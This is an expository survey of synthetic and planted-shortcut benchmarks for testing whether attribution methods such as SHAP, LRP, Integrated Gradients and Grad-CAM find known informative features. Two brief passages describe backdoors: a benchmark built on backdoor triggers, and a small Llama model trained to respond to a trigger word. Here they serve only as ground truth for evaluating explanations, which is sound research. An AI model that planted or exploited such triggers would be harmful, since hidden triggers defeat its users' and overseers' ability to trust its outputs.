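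Synthetic data can still make a test too easy. In *XAI-TRIS*, Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023) object that most earlier benchmarks excluded correlations between an object and its background, which left no suppressors for a method to highlight by mistake. Most of the benchmarks below deliberately include these correlations and come from the Berlin researchers who developed the theory of suppressors.

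### A linear benchmark

*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* extends the two-feature example to images of 8 × 8 pixels. Each image is a weighted sum of three parts:

$$x = \lambda_1\, a\, y + \lambda_2\, d\, \rho + \lambda_3\, \eta$$

Here $y$ is the label ($+1$ or $-1$), $\rho$ is a random number unrelated to the label, and $\eta$ is noise that correlates across pixels. The signal pattern $a$ has one blob in the upper left corner and one in the lower left. The distractor pattern $d$ has one blob in the upper left and one in the upper right. The reference mask consists of the pixels where $a$ is not zero, all in the left half. The upper right corner is not associated with the label, but a model can use it to estimate how much of the upper left's brightness comes from the distractor.

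The researchers generated 100 datasets of 1,000 images at each of five signal strengths. Even at the highest strength, $\lambda_1 = 0.08$, the signal was much weaker than the distractor and the noise, each weighted 0.46. A linear classifier still reached almost perfect accuracy.

The researchers scored the attribution maps in two ways. The first was the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a random pixel inside the mask gets a higher score than a random pixel outside it (0.5 for guessing). For the second, they set a threshold above the scores of at least 90% of the uninformative pixels and calculated the share of pixels above it that were informative. This measure largely ignores informative pixels with low scores, because a model need not use every informative pixel.

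Activation patterns, FIRM, PatternAttribution and PatternNet (which applies activation patterns layer by layer) approached perfect scores. SHAP, LRP and Deep Taylor Decomposition did moderately well. LIME and two forms of permutation importance levelled off at an area of about 0.6, little better than guessing. Permutation importance and LRP gave the upper right corner, which contains only the distractor, much more importance than the lower left, which contains signal without distractor. In a harder version, the researchers removed the lower left blob so that the distractor covered the whole signal. This considerably reduced the precision of the methods prone to highlighting suppressors.

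These results agree with the theory, but the test favored the methods that did best. In linear data of this kind, a pixel is informative exactly when it has a non-zero covariance with the label, and activation patterns measure each pixel's covariance with the output of a model that predicts the label almost perfectly. The mask was also the same for every image. The maps from PatternNet and PatternAttribution for a single image looked much like their averages over all images and barely resembled the image itself. This does no harm when the signal is always in the same place, but in photographs its location varies.

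### Tetrominoes on noisy backgrounds

XAI-TRIS makes the problem harder with images of 64 × 64 pixels and signals that a linear model cannot always detect. The signals are tetrominoes, the four-block shapes from the game Tetris, in the form of a T or an L. Most of the images follow the equation

$$x = \alpha\, R(H a) + (1-\alpha)\, G\eta$$

where $a$ is the shape, $H$ blurs its edges slightly, $R$ moves and rotates it (in one problem only), $\eta$ is the background, and $G$ is an optional blur of the background. The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the signal. There are four problems, each with 40,000 images per background:

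- **Linear:** a T near the top left marks one class and an L near the bottom right marks the other.
- **Multiplicative:** the shapes have the same positions, but the background is multiplied by them, $x = (1 - \alpha\, R(Ha))\, G\eta$. A shape therefore changes the contrast of the background instead of its average brightness.
- **Translations and rotations:** a smaller T or L appears anywhere in the image, turned by a multiple of 90 degrees.
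- **XOR:** both shapes appear in every image, each either brighter or darker than the background. The class depends on whether the two have the same sign.

The mask contains the pixels of the shapes, including their blurred edges. In the linear and multiplicative problems, it covers both positions because the absence of a T is as informative as the presence of an L.

Each problem comes with three backgrounds: white noise, in which every pixel is independent of the others; the same noise after blurring; and greyscale photographs from ImageNet. Blurring creates suppressors because it replaces each pixel by a weighted average of its surroundings, so that neighbouring pixels share much of their noise. For a Gaussian blur with standard deviation $\sigma$, the correlation between two background pixels at distance $r$ is approximately

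$$\mathrm{corr}(r) = e^{-r^2/4\sigma^2}$$

With Clark and colleagues' value of $\sigma = 10$, this gives 0.94 at a distance of 5 pixels and 0.78 at 10. A pixel just outside the shape contains no signal, but a model can use it to estimate the background under the shape almost exactly and subtract it. The accuracies are consistent with this. With white noise, the linear model classified 89.7% of images correctly at $\alpha = 0.03$. With the blurred background, it reached 100% at $\alpha = 0.02$, although the shapes were fainter.

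The XOR problem exposes a difficulty with the definition of an informative feature. The T is bright in half the images of each class and dark in the other half, and so is the L. Each pixel by itself is therefore independent of the label, like the single coin toss in the earlier example. Clark and colleagues describe the mask as the set of pixels that depend statistically on the label, but under a strict reading of the statistical association property, that set would be empty. The mask is still sensible because it marks where the experimenters put the signal.

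### Scoring a map against the mask

Clark and colleagues used three scores, all computed from the absolute values of the map. Precision takes the $k$ pixels with the highest scores, where $k$ is the size of the mask, and reports what fraction of them lie inside it. Importance mass accuracy (IMA) is the share of all importance that falls inside the mask $F$:

$$\mathrm{IMA} = \frac{\sum_{i \in F} |\phi_i|}{\sum_i |\phi_i|}$$

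A map that highlights a quarter of the mask and nothing else has an IMA of 1. A map that spreads importance evenly over the image has an IMA equal to the mask's share of the image area, which is roughly one fifth in the linear problem.

The third score is based on the earth mover's distance, the least work needed to reshape one pile of earth into another. It treats the map as one pile and the mask as the other, with the same total mass:

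$$\mathrm{EMD\ score} = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{OT}(|\phi|, F)}{\delta_{\max}}$$

$\mathrm{OT}$ is the average distance that the importance has to travel, and $\delta_{\max}$ is the largest distance between two pixels in the image. This score gives partial credit for importance close to the mask, whereas IMA treats importance one pixel outside the mask the same as importance in the opposite corner.

None of the scores distinguishes an attribution method's errors from a model's use of suppressors. For the optimal two-feature classifier $x_1 - 1.01\,x_2$, the gradient matches the coefficients exactly, but its IMA is only $1/(1+1.01) \approx 0.50$.

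### Attribution methods against edge filters

Clark and colleagues applied sixteen attribution methods to three kinds of model: a linear classifier (for the linear problem only), a multilayer perceptron, in which each neuron connects to every neuron in the next layer, and a convolutional network. They adjusted $\alpha$ until average accuracy was at least 80%. For comparison, they scored four maps made without a model. Two came from edge filters, which compute how sharply brightness changes from pixel to pixel. The Sobel filter approximates first derivatives, and the Laplace filter approximates second derivatives. The other two maps were random numbers and the absolute values of the image.

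No attribution method was best throughout. Most did worse on the blurred background than on white noise, as one would expect if they highlight suppressors. IMA fell most for the moving shapes. On the blurred background, the Laplace filter beat nearly every attribution method for both the moving shapes and XOR.

The filter did well because a heavily blurred background has almost no sharp changes, so the filter responds mainly to the rim of the tetromino, which belongs to the mask. In a separate illustration, an outline of the shape had a lower EMD score than a map that filled in only part of it, so the score does not especially favour outlines. The filter does not use the model, so a high score on these images is weak evidence that an attribution method has revealed what the model learned. Later experiments with watermarks also use edge filters as a baseline that is independent of the model.

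The comparison is weaker evidence against the attribution methods than it may seem. Clark and colleagues had to make the moving shapes very conspicuous to reach the required accuracy, and they advise caution about those results. Most methods also had higher precision than the model-free maps in most settings. And when a method highlights the background around the shape, the model may in fact be using that background.

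PatternNet and PatternAttribution did well on some problems with fixed shapes but lost their lead when the shapes moved, because no fixed pattern could describe the signal. PatternLocal's good benchmark results came partly from these images. But Gjølbye and colleagues tuned every method's settings on the benchmark's validation images, whereas Clark and colleagues mostly used the defaults, so the two sets of scores are not directly comparable.

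The attribution maps also depended on the choice of model. With moving shapes on white noise, the perceptron reached 88.9% accuracy and the convolutional network 100%. On the blurred background they reached 99.5% and 100%, but their maps still differed greatly. A developer could not have detected this difference from test accuracy. The mask alone is not enough to determine whether the attribution methods worked less well on the perceptron or the perceptron solved the problem differently.

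*The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (2026) uses the tetromino images to test a possible remedy, whitening, which transforms the features so that they no longer correlate. The two-feature example suggests that the result depends on which feature is changed. If one subtracts from $x_1$ the part that $x_2$ predicts and leaves $x_2$ alone, the optimal classifier gives $x_2$ zero weight. Subtracting from $x_2$ the part that $x_1$ predicts instead produces a second feature that contains some of the label and gets a non-zero weight. Choosing the right version therefore requires knowing which feature is the suppressor.

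### Brain scans with artificial lesions

Medical images offer a more natural background. *Benchmarking the Influence of Pre-training on Explanation Performance in MR Image Classification* (Oliveira, Clark and colleagues, 2023) took slices of brain scans from about 1,000 healthy adults and added three to five artificial lesions to each slice. The lesions in a slice were either all round or all irregular, and a VGG16 classified the slices by lesion shape. The lesions served as the mask of informative features. Because the researchers multiplied each lesion with the brain image, its brightness depended on the tissue underneath, and the surrounding tissue could act as a suppressor.

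The researchers compared networks pretrained on ImageNet photographs with networks pretrained to tell female from male brains, and retrained one to five blocks of layers on the lesions. The ImageNet networks were more accurate. But among networks of similar accuracy, those pretrained on brains had more of their highest attribution scores inside the lesions, for every attribution method tested. With ImageNet pretraining, Deconvolution often produced a regular grid across the whole brain.

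Oliveira and colleagues suggest that detectors for cats, dogs and other irrelevant objects remain in the ImageNet networks and disturb the maps. Map quality also varied widely between images, even for accurate models and correctly classified images. This matters because a doctor would see one patient's map, not the average over 2,371 test images.

The mask is less certain here than in the linear benchmark. The classes differ in the shape of the lesions, so a network might need only the lesions' outlines, and precision penalises a map that leaves out the interior. The researchers chose this somewhat artificial task because the more natural one, telling healthy brains from diseased ones, has no obvious mask for a healthy brain. They did not use masks drawn by experts because experts can overlook informative features or mistake a confounder for a sign of disease.

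### Sentences that differ only in gender

For the text benchmark *GECOBench*, Wilming, Schulze and colleagues (2024) took 1,610 sentences from Wikipedia's plot summaries of classic books and wrote a female, a male and a non-binary version of each. For example, "She touches the heart of her Aunt" became "He touches the heart of his Uncle". The model had to identify the version, and the altered words formed the mask. Every other word appeared equally often in all three classes. In a second, harder dataset, the researchers changed only the words that referred to the sentence's subject.

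The model was BERT, a 2018 language model trained on Wikipedia and books. After retraining, its variants were between 98.7% and 99.8% accurate on the first dataset and between 90.2% and 98.8% on the second. On the second dataset, however, most attribution methods placed less than a quarter of the importance on the altered words. Integrated Gradients did best for all BERT variants. No method did as well as a simple covariance between words and labels, which the researchers computed without any model.

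Wilming and colleagues also trained a small network with a single attention layer from scratch on these sentences. Nearly all attribution methods scored higher on this network than on BERT, and gradient times input scored close to the covariance. They conclude that gender stereotypes from BERT's original training affected its attribution maps. Retraining the part of BERT that represents individual words also raised the scores, which supports their conclusion. But the small network also differs from BERT in size and depth, so the comparison does not show that stereotypes caused BERT's lower scores.

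One example shows how hard it can be to interpret a mismatch between an attribution map and the words known to be informative. For one variant of BERT, gradient times input correctly gave high importance to "she". For a variant with more retraining, it gave high importance to the name "Bella" instead. The name is uninformative in these data because it occurs in all three versions, but BERT may well have learned elsewhere that Bella is a woman's name. If the model used the name, the map received a lower score even though it described the model correctly.

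### Networks with known internals

One way to avoid this ambiguity is to build the model as well as the data. In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) set the weights of small neural networks by hand so that each network performs one simple operation. In one network, a yes-or-no feature cancels the effect of a numerical one. They tested attribution methods on these networks and on networks trained to do the same tasks.

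The approach is good at finding software faults. In one handmade network, some features add the same amount to the score of every class. Converting the scores to probabilities removes this common amount, so these features have no effect on the probabilities and should get no importance. DeepLIFT, which compares each neuron's activation with its activation for a reference input, gave them a lot of importance, with an average error of 62.9. Lee and colleagues traced this to Captum, a widely used software library, which applied a normalisation step at the wrong stage. Moving the step to the right place reduced the error to zero. With a trained network, such an error could have been mistaken for a property of the network, although DeepLIFT's error on the trained version was only 0.002.

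A method's performance on a handmade network may also be a poor predictor of its performance on a trained one. On the task with cancelling features, Integrated Gradients had a mean squared error of 0.175 for the handmade network and 0.060 for the trained one. In the handmade network, a cancellation switches off a ReLU unit, so the gradient is zero and neither feature gets any importance. Lee and colleagues suspect that trained networks spread the cancellation over many units, which leaves some gradient intact.

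The reference scores in XAI-Units also measure something different from the masks above. Lee and colleagues derived most of them by setting inputs to a reference value, usually zero, and recording how the output changes. By this measure a suppressor is important, because replacing it changes the output. A map of the classifier $x_1 - 1.01\,x_2$ that assigned no importance to $x_2$ would therefore be correct according to XAI-TRIS and wrong according to XAI-Units.

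*XAI-Units* also includes trained models for images and text. The image test placed shapes or pictures of dinosaurs on textured backgrounds. When every object was equally common on every background, three attribution methods assigned 94–96% of the importance to the object for a convolutional network. When certain objects appeared more often on certain backgrounds, that share fell to 50–53%. For a vision transformer, which processes an image as a set of patches, it fell from 68–71% to 49–58%. It is encouraging that the attributions changed when the background became informative. The researchers infer that the models relied on the background, but they report no separate check of this, such as swapping the backgrounds at test time.

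For text, they trained a small version of the language model Llama 3.2 to give a fixed response whenever a trigger word occurred. In the version that responded to the trigger most reliably, deleting one word at a time assigned all the importance to the trigger, while Integrated Gradients assigned it only 4%. Deletion has an advantage in this test because removing the trigger stops the response. For the less reliable version, no method assigned more than 8% of the importance to the trigger.

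### What a wrong answer means

Experimenters who generate their own data know every informative feature, which they cannot know for a collection of photographs. They can also change one property at a time, such as the blur of the background, and see how the maps change. *EXACT* (Clark, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) uses these advantages in a public platform that combines the linear, tetromino and brain benchmarks. Developers submit the code of an attribution method, and the platform scores it on hidden test images and ranks it. All methods explain the same pretrained models, so differences in model accuracy cannot affect the ranking.

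The ranking still treats the mask as the correct answer, which ideally requires that those models learned only the patterns inside it. *EXACT* acknowledges this and notes that models in practice also use suppressors. Models can also use accidental patterns. When the linear benchmark contained no signal at all, the classifier still got 60% of its training images right, but only half of the new ones. A map showing the pixels behind those accidental successes would describe the model accurately but score no better than chance. A low score can therefore mean that the attribution method failed, that the model used something outside the mask, or both.

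Tabular data raises a further problem because a feature's contribution can differ from row to row. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) criticises earlier tabular benchmarks because their correct answers describe only the dataset as a whole or suit only certain attribution methods. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) provides a correct answer for each row, using data with 20 features, of which five or six are informative. For its non-linear tasks, it calculates these answers by multiplying each input by the gradient of the generating function, which favours attribution methods that use the same formula.

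The simplicity of the images also limits how far the results generalize. A tetromino on blurred noise is far easier to pick out than most objects in a photograph, and real backgrounds contain edges that a Laplace filter would also highlight. *Scrutinizing XAI* therefore recommends simulations that resemble the intended application.

Apart from the object and background test in *XAI-Units*, these benchmarks do not keep a structure visible while changing whether it is informative, which limits their use for testing how well methods detect confounders. The linear benchmark includes data without any signal, but setting $\lambda_1$ to zero also removes the signal's blobs from the image, so these data cannot be used to measure how often a method would highlight a visible mark that the model had no reason to use.

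## Tests that plant a shortcut in real data

Real photographs are full of edges and textures, so an artifact added to them is one of many features that could matter to the model, as a natural confounder would be. Experimenters know where the artifact is and how well it predicts the label, but the test's value depends on how well they check that the trained model relies on it. If the model learned the intended task instead, an attribution map that doesn't highlight the artifact is correct.

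### Birds on sky, dogs on bamboo

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, pasted every bird in a collection of animal pictures onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. They trained a convolutional network to tell the birds from the dogs. To check that it used the backgrounds, they tested it on skies and bamboo forests with no animals in them, and it labeled 97% of them as the animal paired with that background.

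Adebayo and colleagues applied fifteen attribution methods to 190 of the composite pictures and compared the maps with two masks. The plain mask gives full importance to the background and none to the animal. The weighted mask multiplies the plain one by the method's own map of the empty background, so that a patch of sky counts only if the method highlights it when no bird is there. They compared maps and masks using the structural similarity index (SSIM), which measures how closely two images match in local brightness, contrast and pattern, and is 1 if they are identical. Scores ranged from 0.78 to 0.98 with the weighted mask. Thirteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70 with the plain mask, and the other two scored below 0.08. Random maps scored practically zero. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that the methods can diagnose a spurious background, although people shown such maps were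 unsure how to judge the model.

The high scores are less impressive than they look, because the weighted mask comes from the method being tested. The score measures whether the method's map of a bird on a sky resembles its map of the same sky without the bird. Even an edge filter would produce the same values in both maps, except on the bird and along its outline. The scores also depend heavily on the choice of mask. VarGrad, which measures how much the gradient varies across noisy copies of the image, had the best score with the weighted mask (0.98) and the second worst with the plain one (0.075).

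Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2022), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, raise a more basic objection. They trained a model on the same data and found that it was highly accurate on the backgrounds alone, on the animals alone, and on both together. The 97% result therefore shows that the background is enough to classify a picture, but not that the model ignores the animal when there is one. If the model uses both, a map that highlights the animal is right but is marked wrong when scored against the mask.

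*Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021), an earlier version of the paper with appendices, adds that a background with the dog cut out still shows the dog's outline. A map that highlights everything except the dog could therefore come from a model that recognises dogs by their outline.

### Making the artifact indispensable

Zhou and colleagues' remedy is to make the original content of the images a poor guide to the label, so that only a model that uses the artifact can be accurate. For two classes the procedure is as follows:

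1. Keep each image's label with probability $r$, and otherwise switch it to the other class.
2. Add an artifact according to the new label. For example, put a watermark on every image that is now in the positive class and on no other.
3. Train a model on the result and measure its accuracy $p$ on test images prepared in the same way.
4. If $p$ is greater than $\max(r, 1-r)$, the model must be using the artifact. Calculate how much of the importance in its attribution maps falls where the artifact can appear.

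The bound in step 4 holds because the original content can predict the new label only through the old one. Someone who recognised every bird would match the new labels in a fraction $r$ of cases, or in a fraction $1-r$ by always giving the opposite answer. With $r = 0.8$, recognising every bird gives 80% accuracy. With $r = 0.5$, the new labels are random, so recognising the bird doesn't help predict them. The experiment with sky and bamboo kept the original labels, so $r = 1$ and the bound is 100%. No accuracy could therefore prove that the model used the background.

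A model could also exceed the bound by luck on a finite test set. If the test set has $N$ images and $p^* = \max(r, 1-r)$, the probability of getting at least a fraction $p$ of them right without the artifact is at most

$$\sum_{n=\lfloor pN \rfloor}^{N} \binom{N}{n} (p^*)^n (1-p^*)^{N-n}$$

For 200 test images, $r = 0.8$ and an accuracy of 95%, this is about one in a billion.

As with the tetrominoes, the mask must also cover places where the absence of an artifact is informative. If positive images have a watermark at the top and negative images have one at the bottom, a model can classify all of them by looking only at the top. An accurate map of a negative image would then highlight the empty top edge, which would be scored as an error if the mask covered only the visible watermark. Zhou and colleagues therefore use the same mask for every image, the union of all the areas that any of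 the artifacts could change. If the watermark appears at a random position within a rectangle, the mask is the whole rectangle, even in images without a watermark.

*A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) uses a related method, based on backdoor attacks, to obtain its reference masks. These attacks manipulate a model so that a small trigger pattern controls its prediction, and the benchmark treats the trigger as the correct attribution.

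### Five artifacts and five methods

For their image experiments, Zhou and colleagues collected photographs of eight bird species from Flickr, with 1,000 training images of each. The species formed four pairs that are easy to confuse, such as the common tern and Forster's tern. The model was a ResNet-34, a standard convolutional network, trained from scratch. The researchers chose five artifacts that could plausibly enter a dataset by accident:

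- blurring of everything outside a circle in the middle;
- dimming of the centre;
- a vertical stripe with shifted colours;
- a vertical stripe in which some pixels have random colours;
- a watermark reading "IMG" and four random digits.

In the main experiment, they trained 100 models with $r = 0.5$ and added the artifact only to the positive class. About 70 of the models exceeded 95% accuracy, which is impossible without the artifact. For these models, they calculated the share of importance inside the mask, the same quantity as importance mass accuracy in XAI-TRIS. Ideally, this share would be close to 100%, whatever the size of the mask.

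None of the five methods achieved this consistently. They were the gradient, SmoothGrad (which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image), Grad-CAM, LIME and Gradient SHAP. Gradient SHAP did best, giving on average 69% of the importance to the area inside the mask, which covered 40% of the image. That is about three times as much importance per pixel inside the mask as outside, but nearly a third of the importance still fell on parts of the image with no information about the label. The results also depended heavily on the kind of artifact, which a developer searching for an unknown confounder cannot know in advance.

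The methods were better at detecting a watermark than at showing that one was missing. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the model predicts the negative class by default when it detects no watermark. Methods that alter the image, such as LIME, can hide a watermark and record the effect, but they are unlikely to create one by hiding other parts of the picture. An attribution map for an image without a watermark may therefore suggest that the model based its decision on the bird. According to the MIT News article *How well do explanation methods for machine-learning models work?*, all the methods in the study had this weakness.

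Pixels outside the mask can contribute to the model's accuracy as suppressors, although Zhou and colleagues infer that they cannot, because with $r = 0.5$ nothing outside the mask is informative. For example, knowing how bright the rest of a photograph is helps in deciding whether someone has dimmed its centre, since the centre may be dark only because the day was. An accurate model could well compare the two, and a map faithful to the model would then give some importance to the surroundings. This effect is probably small for the watermark, but it could explain part of the shortfall for dimming and colour shifts.

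It less easily explains what happened during training. At the start, a model's accuracy is near 50% and it makes little use of the artifact. As accuracy rises towards 100%, the model must rely increasingly on the artifact, so the share of importance inside the mask should rise too. That share rose consistently for SHAP with watermarks, but the trend was slight or noisy for the other combinations of method and artifact. This experiment bears directly on detecting confounders because the test images stay the same while the model's reliance changes.

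The researchers also varied how conspicuous the artifact was without changing the mask, for instance by making the watermark's text between 7 and 15 pixels high. SHAP gave larger watermarks more importance, so it did worse on the small ones, which people are most likely to overlook and need help finding. The researchers found no consistent trend elsewhere.

### Dividing the credit between bird and artifact

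When $r$ is greater than 0.5, both the bird and the artifact are informative, and a model may use both. No single correct division of importance exists in this case, but Zhou and colleagues derive a lower bound for the artifact's share from Shapley values. The payoff is accuracy, and there are two players: $M$, the pixels that the artifact can change, and $O$, all the others. Let $a(S)$ be the expected accuracy when only the pixels in $S$ are available. Each player may arrive first or second, so

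$$v(M) = \tfrac12\big[a(M) - a(\varnothing)\big] + \tfrac12\big[a(M \cup O) - a(O)\big]$$

$$v(O) = \tfrac12\big[a(O) - a(\varnothing)\big] + \tfrac12\big[a(M \cup O) - a(M)\big]$$

With two equally common classes, $a(\varnothing) = 0.5$. The artifact determines the label completely, so $a(M)$ and $a(M \cup O)$ both equal the model's accuracy $p$. The bird alone allows an accuracy of at most $r$. Substituting these values gives

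$$\frac{v(M)}{v(M) + v(O)} = \frac{2p - 0.5 - a(O)}{2p - 1} \;\ge\; \frac{2p - 0.5 - r}{2p - 1}$$

For a nearly perfect model, with $p \approx 1$, the bound is $1.5 - r$.

Suppose that $r = 0.8$ and the bird alone gives the full 80% accuracy. The artifact raises accuracy from 50% to 100% if it is added first and from 80% to 100% if it is added second, an average contribution of 35 percentage points. The bird contributes 30 points if it is added first and nothing if it is added second, an average of 15. The artifact's share is therefore 35 out of 50, or 70%. Its share would be larger if the bird alone gave less than 80%, so any share between 70% and 100% is acceptable.

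Zhou and colleagues trained 120 models with values of $r$ from 0.5 to 1. For watermarks, SHAP's share fell clearly as $r$ rose, as expected of a model that can make more use of the bird. The gradient stayed near the acceptable range for images with a watermark, but not for those without. The other artifacts showed no such trend, even with SHAP. Whether the two species looked alike also did not seem to matter, although the bird should be easier for a model to use when they look different.

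These results are harder to interpret than those for $r = 0.5$. The bound divides accuracy over a whole dataset, whereas a SHAP map divides the class score of one image. Sarpong and Commey stress that Shapley values depend on how one defines the payoff of a set of features, so a SHAP map can violate the bound and still be a correct Shapley calculation for its own payoff. $a(S)$ also depends only on the model's predictions for the images in the dataset. All perfect models make the same predictions on these images, so the formula assigns them the same shares, even if one ignores the bird. The appendix calls one consequence of the definition counter-intuitive and leaves open whether it is reasonable.

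The researchers recommend first testing the attribution method on models that are certain to use a known feature, before interpreting its maps for a real model. This advice does not depend on the bound.

### Decisive articles in beer reviews

The same procedure works for text. Zhou and colleagues gave 12,000 beer reviews random labels, then changed every article ("a", "an" or "the") to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative, so that only the articles predicted the label. The model was an LSTM, a type of network that reads text word by word, with an attention layer on top. The attention layer gives each word a weight that determines how much the word counts in the final summary of the text, and the weights add up to 1. People often read these weights as attributions.

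The model was more than 97% accurate. The articles made up 7.9% of the words and received 8.6% of the attention. Their average share of the attention over eleven training runs was 10.3%. A developer looking at the attention weights would have been unlikely to notice that the model depended entirely on articles.

In a second experiment, only the articles in one half of each review depended on the label. In the other half, the researchers picked "a" or "the" at random and used it throughout. These uninformative articles serve as a control, because they are the same words in the same review but carry no information about the label. Each group made up about 4% of the words. When the informative articles were in the second half, they received 12.0% of the attention and the uninformative ones 12.6%. When the informative articles came first, they received 15.9% and the others 5.9%, but the results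 varied greatly between training runs.

One possible reason is that the attention layer weights the LSTM's internal state at each word rather than the word itself, and that state also contains information about neighbouring words. A large weight on a noun may pass on information from the article before it. The weights could then accurately reflect what the last layer uses and still be a poor guide to the shortcut.

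Zhou and colleagues also tested rationale models, which first select some of the words and then classify the text from those words alone. When all articles were informative, these models mostly selected the right words. When only half were informative, the models often selected uninformative articles too. This design keeps unselected words from affecting the prediction, but the selection can still include words that have no effect on it.

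### Shortcuts made of one word or two

Random labels leave the model nothing to learn except the artifact, which makes the test rigorous but unlike most real cases. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, instead planted shortcuts in models that also learned their ordinary task. They used two collections of film reviews, in which the task was to tell positive reviews from negative ones, and a collection of Wikipedia comments, in which the task was to detect toxic ones. They enlarged each training set by 20% with altered copies of its texts. Into these copies they inserted made-up words and set the label by one of three rules:

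- **Single token:** one word means class 0 and another means class 1.
- **Token in context:** the same two words determine the label, but only if a third word is also present.
- **Ordered pair:** both words are present, and the one that comes first determines the label.

For the two-word rules, the researchers also inserted one of the words into some of the ordinary texts without changing the label. As a result, the word alone did not indicate either class or show that a text was artificial.

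To test reliance on the shortcut, they used new texts in which it determined the label. Models trained with the shortcut were at least 99.7% accurate on these texts, while models trained on the original data scored 50%. The shortcut was therefore sufficient to classify the texts, and necessary because nothing else in them predicted the label. On the original test sets, accuracy fell by at most 0.6 percentage points on average, so the models trained with the shortcut had also learned the ordinary task.

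The researchers then measured what fraction of the shortcut words appeared at the top of each method's ranking, looking at the first word for single tokens and the first two for the other rules. The results for the longer film reviews, from IMDB, show how strongly this precision depended on the details:

| Method | LSTM: single | LSTM: in context | LSTM: ordered | BERT: single | BERT: in context | BERT: ordered |
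|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, length of the vector | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Gradient, mean of the entries | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| Gradient times input | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Integrated Gradients from zero | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Integrated Gradients from a placeholder word | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
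| LIME, 3,000 variants | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.71 |

A language model represents each word by a long list of numbers, so the gradient for a word is a vector that must be reduced to a single score. Taking the vector's length worked very well for BERT, but taking the mean of its entries, as some earlier studies had done, worked badly, presumably because positive and negative entries cancel. For the LSTM, ranking words by vector length revealed single words but only about one word of each pair. In the Wikipedia comments, a reader would have had to check an average of 26 ranked words to find both parts of a shortcut in context.

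A method that worked with a one-word shortcut could therefore fail with a two-word shortcut or on a different network. Bastings and colleagues suspect that BERT's residual connections, which let signals skip layers, make its gradients less noisy. Each result comes from a single training run, so small differences in the table mean little.

The check that the model relies on the shortcut is convincing, but the scores come only from texts in which the shortcut decides the label. They do not measure how often a method would rank the made-up words first if the model did not use them. The researchers could have run this control on the ordinary texts with one inserted word. It matters all the more because *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) reports that attribution methods for BERT-type models favour certain words and positions, partly because of the method itself. In the older BERT model, they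 mostly favoured positions near the end of the text.

### Coughs in happy speech

In *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models*, Bolaños, Pepino and colleagues (2025) took recordings of speech labelled happy, angry, sad or neutral and added a cough at a random moment to every happy one. The area under the ROC curve for recognising happy speech was 0.761 with the original recordings and 0.943 with the coughs added, which is good evidence that the model had learned to use the coughs.

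The researchers used a method similar to LIME to find the moments that mattered. They divided each recording into tenth-of-a-second segments, silenced random stretches to make thousands of variants, and fitted a random forest (an average of many decision trees) instead of a linear model. They scored each segment by how much the forest used it. These scores located the coughs with an area under the curve of 0.92.

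This is one of the better results for any attribution method with a planted shortcut, but the setting may have helped, because a cough is short and well defined in time, and silencing it removes it almost completely. In the one recording for which Bolaños and colleagues compare the two models, the method also gave the cough some importance for the model trained without coughs, alongside words such as "great". They think the cough did affect this model's score, because its training data probably contained few coughs. If so, the explanation was faithful to the model, but a developer could have mistaken it for a sign of a confounder. The paper does not report how well this model's importance scores would have located the coughs, so there is no baseline for the 0.92.

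The same study tested attribution methods on a model that counted bass drum hits in sequences of drum sounds. A deletion test rated SHAP as the best method, but SHAP was the worst when judged by the known positions of the hits.

### Weaker shortcuts and newer models

Natural shortcuts are often rare or unreliable, so some recent tests plant one and vary how strongly it is associated with a class. In *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, Hinns and Martens (2025) trained networks to tell horses from zebras, with a watermark in a random corner of some zebra pictures. They tested all networks on the same images, in which every zebra had a watermark. They computed LRP maps for these images, divided each image into named parts such as eyes, mane and watermark, and ranked twelve parts by average importance per pixel.

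The watermark stood out clearly in the averaged LRP maps once about 15% of the zebras in the training set had one. The reliance check showed a clear effect only at higher percentages. Up to 25%, removing the watermarks from the test images changed accuracy by no more than about 4 percentage points. At the strongest association, the difference was 50 points, which means that the network relied only on the watermark. Since only the training data differed, the change in the watermark's rank must come from the networks. This is evidence that averaged LRP maps can respond to what a model has learned.

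Hinns and Martens conclude that the maps show a reliance on the watermark that can be missed when looking only at accuracy. That is plausible, because a watermark can shift a model's score for "zebra" without changing its decision. But the maps and the check disagree between 15% and 25%, which would also happen if the maps showed a reliance that didn't exist. Measuring how much the score changes when the watermark is removed would have been a more sensitive check.

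A small exercise in the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) also gives an encouraging result. It places a white square in the top left corner of every car image in a training set of cats and cars. The trained model was 98% accurate on images with the square and 63% accurate on images without it. When the square was present, the highest value in the map fell inside it in 96% of cases for the gradient and 100% for Grad-CAM. When the square was missing, the highest value fell where it would have been in 56% and 92% of cases. Grad-CAM could thus point to an informative absence, perhaps because the square always had the same position. Most of Zhou and colleagues' maps did not do this well. For a model trained without the square, neither method's highest value ever fell in the square's position. Clark and colleagues, by contrast, found that watermarks in photographs were prominent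 in the maps whatever the training set.

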